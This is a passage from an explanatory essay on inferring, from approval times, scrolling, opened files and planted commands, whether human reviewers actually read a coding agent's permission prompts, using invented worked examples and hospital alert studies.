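In an invented example, 70% of a team's approvals are reflexive, meaning that nobody read the prompt, and the other 30% are careful. The median latency is 1.5 seconds for reflexive approvals and 9 seconds for careful ones. Both groups follow a log-normal distribution, in which no time is negative and a few are very long. The natural logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both groups. About two-thirds of reflexive approvals therefore take between 0.8 and 2.7 seconds, and about two-thirds of careful ones take between 4.9 and 16.4 seconds.

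The team classifies every approval under 3 seconds as fast. For a group with median m, the share of fast approvals is

Φ((ln 3 − ln m) / 0.6),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. That works out to Φ(1.16), or 87.6%, for reflexive approvals and Φ(−1.83), or 3.4%, for careful ones. Out of 1,000 approvals:

| | Under 3 s | 3 s or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
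| Reflexive | 613 | 87 | 700 |
| Careful | 10 | 290 | 300 |
| Share that is reflexive | 98% | 23% | 70% |

A fast approval is almost certainly reflexive, but so is nearly one slow approval in four.

Now suppose that for 30% of the reflexive approvals, the person was away when the prompt appeared, then came back and approved it without reading it. That moves 184 of the fast reflexive approvals into the slow column, which then contains 271 reflexive approvals and 290 careful ones. About 48% of slow approvals are now reflexive, so the team can infer almost nothing from a slow approval about whether the person read the prompt. The share of fast approvals that are reflexive barely changes, at just under 98%.

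A higher threshold helps much less when people leave their desks:

| Threshold | Reflexive among fast approvals | Reflexive among slow approvals | Reflexive among slow approvals, with absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | nearly 100% | 64% | 66% |
| 3 s | 98% | 23% | 48% |
| 5 s | 93% | 6% | 47% |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 seconds does little to remove approvals that were slow only because the reviewer was away, since a ten-minute absence exceeds both thresholds. Recording when the review window was in front would help more.

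The 98% figure also depends on the example having no familiar commands. Suppose half of the careful approvals were for commands that people recognised at once, with the same 1.5-second median as reflexive approvals. Then 136 careful approvals would be fast instead of 10, and only about 82% of fast approvals would be reflexive.

A team with real logs wouldn't know which approvals were reflexive. It could fit two overlapping curves to the approval times and treat the faster one as reflexive, but the curves might only reflect differences in request length. If the agent sends both short test commands and long database queries, careful reviewers would answer the short commands faster, which can produce two peaks even when no approval is reflexive.

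### Other signals in the log

Scrolling provides another one-sided test. If a screen shows 50 lines at a time and the reviewer of a 200-line diff never scrolls, 150 lines never appeared on the screen. But a reviewer can scroll to the end in a second or two without reading, so scrolling is weak evidence of care.

Records of opened files are more informative, particularly when the prompt doesn't show what matters. If a developer approves `python cleanup.py` without opening the file, she probably didn't base her approval on its contents, unless she wrote the file or read it in another program. Hospital logs contain a similar signal. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, doctors opened the patient's record straight after 34% of 616 alerts. The share was 28% for alerts that only gave information and 55% for those that recommended a medication. A low rate may therefore mean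 the requests needed no further checking, so a team should compare only prompts of the same kind.

Suppose reviewers open the relevant file before 60% of careful approvals and 5% of reflexive ones (these rates are also invented). Among the slow approvals in the example with absences, 48% were reflexive. That share falls to about 7% when the reviewer opened the file and rises to about 69% when they didn't. So one good signal can separate reflexive from careful approvals much better than an improved time threshold can. Further signals would add less than they seem to, because someone who opens files probably also scrolls, and a calculation that treated the two as independent would count much of the same evidence twice.

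Coding agents run tests themselves, so the log has to distinguish the agent's tests from the reviewer's. A reviewer may also run a test without understanding the result. Some people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment ran a test that exposed the fault but didn't recognise what it meant.

A human-written comment that identifies a specific problem in a specific line is good evidence that someone examined that line. The absence of comments is much weaker evidence that the reviewer was careless.

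### Whether latency grows with length

A reader takes longer over a long command than a short one, while someone who approves by reflex takes about the same time over both. The increase in latency per extra word may therefore be more useful than the latency itself. Here are two developers' median times, again with invented numbers:

| | 5-word commands | 20-word commands | Extra time per word | Implied reading speed |
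|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2.0 s | 5.6 s | 0.24 s | 250 words a minute |
| Developer B | 1.9 s | 2.1 s | 0.013 s | 4,500 words a minute |

Developers A and B look almost identical on short commands. The longer commands show that A is probably reading and that B can't be reading most of them in full. Comparing short and long commands also removes each person's usual time for noticing a prompt and pressing a key, because that time is the same for both.

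This measure needs many prompts, and it describes a person's habits over a period, not any single approval. It can also mislead. Developer B may see the same long commands every day and recognise them. Developer A may take longer only because the interface makes her scroll to the end of a long command before approving it.

People should also take longer to answer riskier requests if they review them more carefully. The safety alerts at Duke fit this pattern, but the extra clicks and typing they required could explain much of the difference. In hospital care, alerts that doctors could simply accept stayed open for a median of 2.2 seconds, and those that required a typed or selected answer for 7.1 seconds. A fair comparison would use risky and harmless prompts that have the same length and take the same number of clicks to answer.

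### Changes over a session

Falling latency can mean declining care or growing familiarity. When Duke introduced an alert about high blood pressure, the median time doctors kept it open fell from 10 seconds to 6 by the third month and then stayed there. That pattern looks more like doctors learning the alert than steadily losing interest, although the two can happen together.

Average times can also fall because the group being averaged changes. Only doctors who had seen the Singapore alert at least 60 times could contribute to the average for the 60th viewing, and those doctors may have been faster from the start. A team should follow the same people through a session instead of comparing everyone's early prompts with the late prompts of whoever is still working.

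If a developer speeds up only on commands she has seen before, familiarity is the more likely explanation. If she speeds up just as much on new commands, and no longer spends more time on long commands than on short ones, she has probably stopped reading. A drop in her catch rate on planted items would be stronger evidence, but few people will see enough planted items in one session to measure a drop.

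### Calibrating the logs

A team can base a review-time threshold on reading speed, but it needs other evidence of attention to find out how often that threshold is wrong. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* relied only on a log of which alerts doctors overrode, and recommended devices such as eye trackers to measure whether doctors pay attention.

A team could calibrate approval times against gaze by tracking the eyes of a few dozen developers during ordinary work and recording whether they looked at every part of each command before approving it. It would then calculate how many fast and slow approvals came from people who hadn't looked at the whole command, with separate figures for short, long and familiar commands. It should choose the thresholds for fast and slow using one group of people and test them on another, since thresholds usually look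 better on the data used to choose them.

A team can also calibrate against planted items by adapting the method that educational researchers use with accuracy data. Permission prompts have no fixed chance score like the 25% on a four-option question, but people who don't read should block planted and harmless prompts equally often. Suppose a team plants 240 dangerous commands among 4,800 harmless ones, with these invented results:

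| Time taken to decide | Planted commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 s | 1 of 50 (2%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| 1 to 2 s | 3 of 70 (4%) | 55 of 1,500 (4%) |
| 2 to 3 s | 8 of 40 (20%) | 21 of 700 (3%) |
| More than 3 s | 48 of 80 (60%) | 48 of 1,600 (3%) |

Below two seconds, there is no sign that people distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones, so two seconds is a reasonable threshold for this team. A three-second threshold would have included some decisions by people who were clearly reading. However, with only three blocked commands out of 70, the true catch rate between one and two seconds could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. The team also has to include denials in this analysis, because if it looked only at approvals, every dangerous command would count as a miss.

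Calibration has to happen in conditions like those where the team will use the logs. People in a laboratory may stay at their desks throughout, so calibration there can leave out the absences that make slow approvals hard to interpret.

### Estimates for groups and verdicts on individuals

Once a team knows its error rates, it can correct an average for them. Let s be the share of reflexive approvals that fall under the threshold, q the share of careful approvals that do, and f the share of all approvals that do. The share of approvals that are reflexive is then

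p = (f − q) / (s − q).

In the worked example without absences, f is 62.3%, s is 87.6% and q is 3.4%. From these values, the team can recover the true figure of 70% without knowing which approvals were reflexive.

When reviewers are sometimes away, only 43.9% of approvals are fast. Error rates from a laboratory where nobody left the room don't account for these absences, so a team that still used them to correct its estimate would conclude that 48% of approvals were reflexive, although the true share is still 70%.

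A group average can also change because the agent's requests change. If the agent asks to run short, familiar commands more often, fast approvals will become more common even if everyone is as careful as before. So comparing approvals of the same kinds of command from month to month is safer than comparing totals.

Judging individuals is harder because people read at different speeds. A careful developer who takes a median of 4 seconds per prompt instead of 9 would approve about 32% of prompts in under 3 seconds, compared with 3% for the typical careful developer. Collecting more of her approvals would only measure her speed more precisely, and she would still look less careful than a slower reader who took the same care.

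People also differ for reasons that a log doesn't show. In the Singapore data, differences between doctors accounted for about 72% of the variation in dismissals that the researchers' model didn't explain. Some of those doctors may have been careless and others may have had patients who needed their catheters, but a manager couldn't distinguish the two using only the log.

The safest way to use a single fast approval is to have the software ask the developer for a second look before a dangerous command runs. If the request is unnecessary, the developer loses a few seconds, but an error does much more harm when a manager uses the same approval as evidence of misconduct.

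### What happens once latency counts

A reviewer who knows that approvals under three seconds look bad can wait before approving. In the worked example, 98% of the approvals under the three-second threshold were reflexive, and the other ten were careful. If everyone who approved by reflex waited until three seconds had passed, the threshold would flag only the ten careful approvals.

Disabling the approve button for three seconds might get some people to read the command while they wait. But the log would no longer contain approvals made in under three seconds, which are the team's best evidence that someone didn't read the command. Requiring a typed reason also lengthens every approval, and part of the added time is just typing.

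Employers can also push people to review faster. According to ProPublica, Cigna gave its doctors a monthly scorecard that showed how quickly they had cleared PXDX cases. A software company that rewards developers for answering prompts quickly should expect more fast approvals, and it would be unfair to blame those only on individual carelessness.

If many approvals start to appear just above the time threshold, people are probably waiting it out. A delay that increases with command length is harder to fake by hand, because a person would have to judge each command's length and wait accordingly. But a small script could do this easily, and could also scroll through the diff and open the relevant files. A team that scores people on these signals will therefore need planted items to check whether the signals still indicate careful review as well as they did when the team calibrated them.
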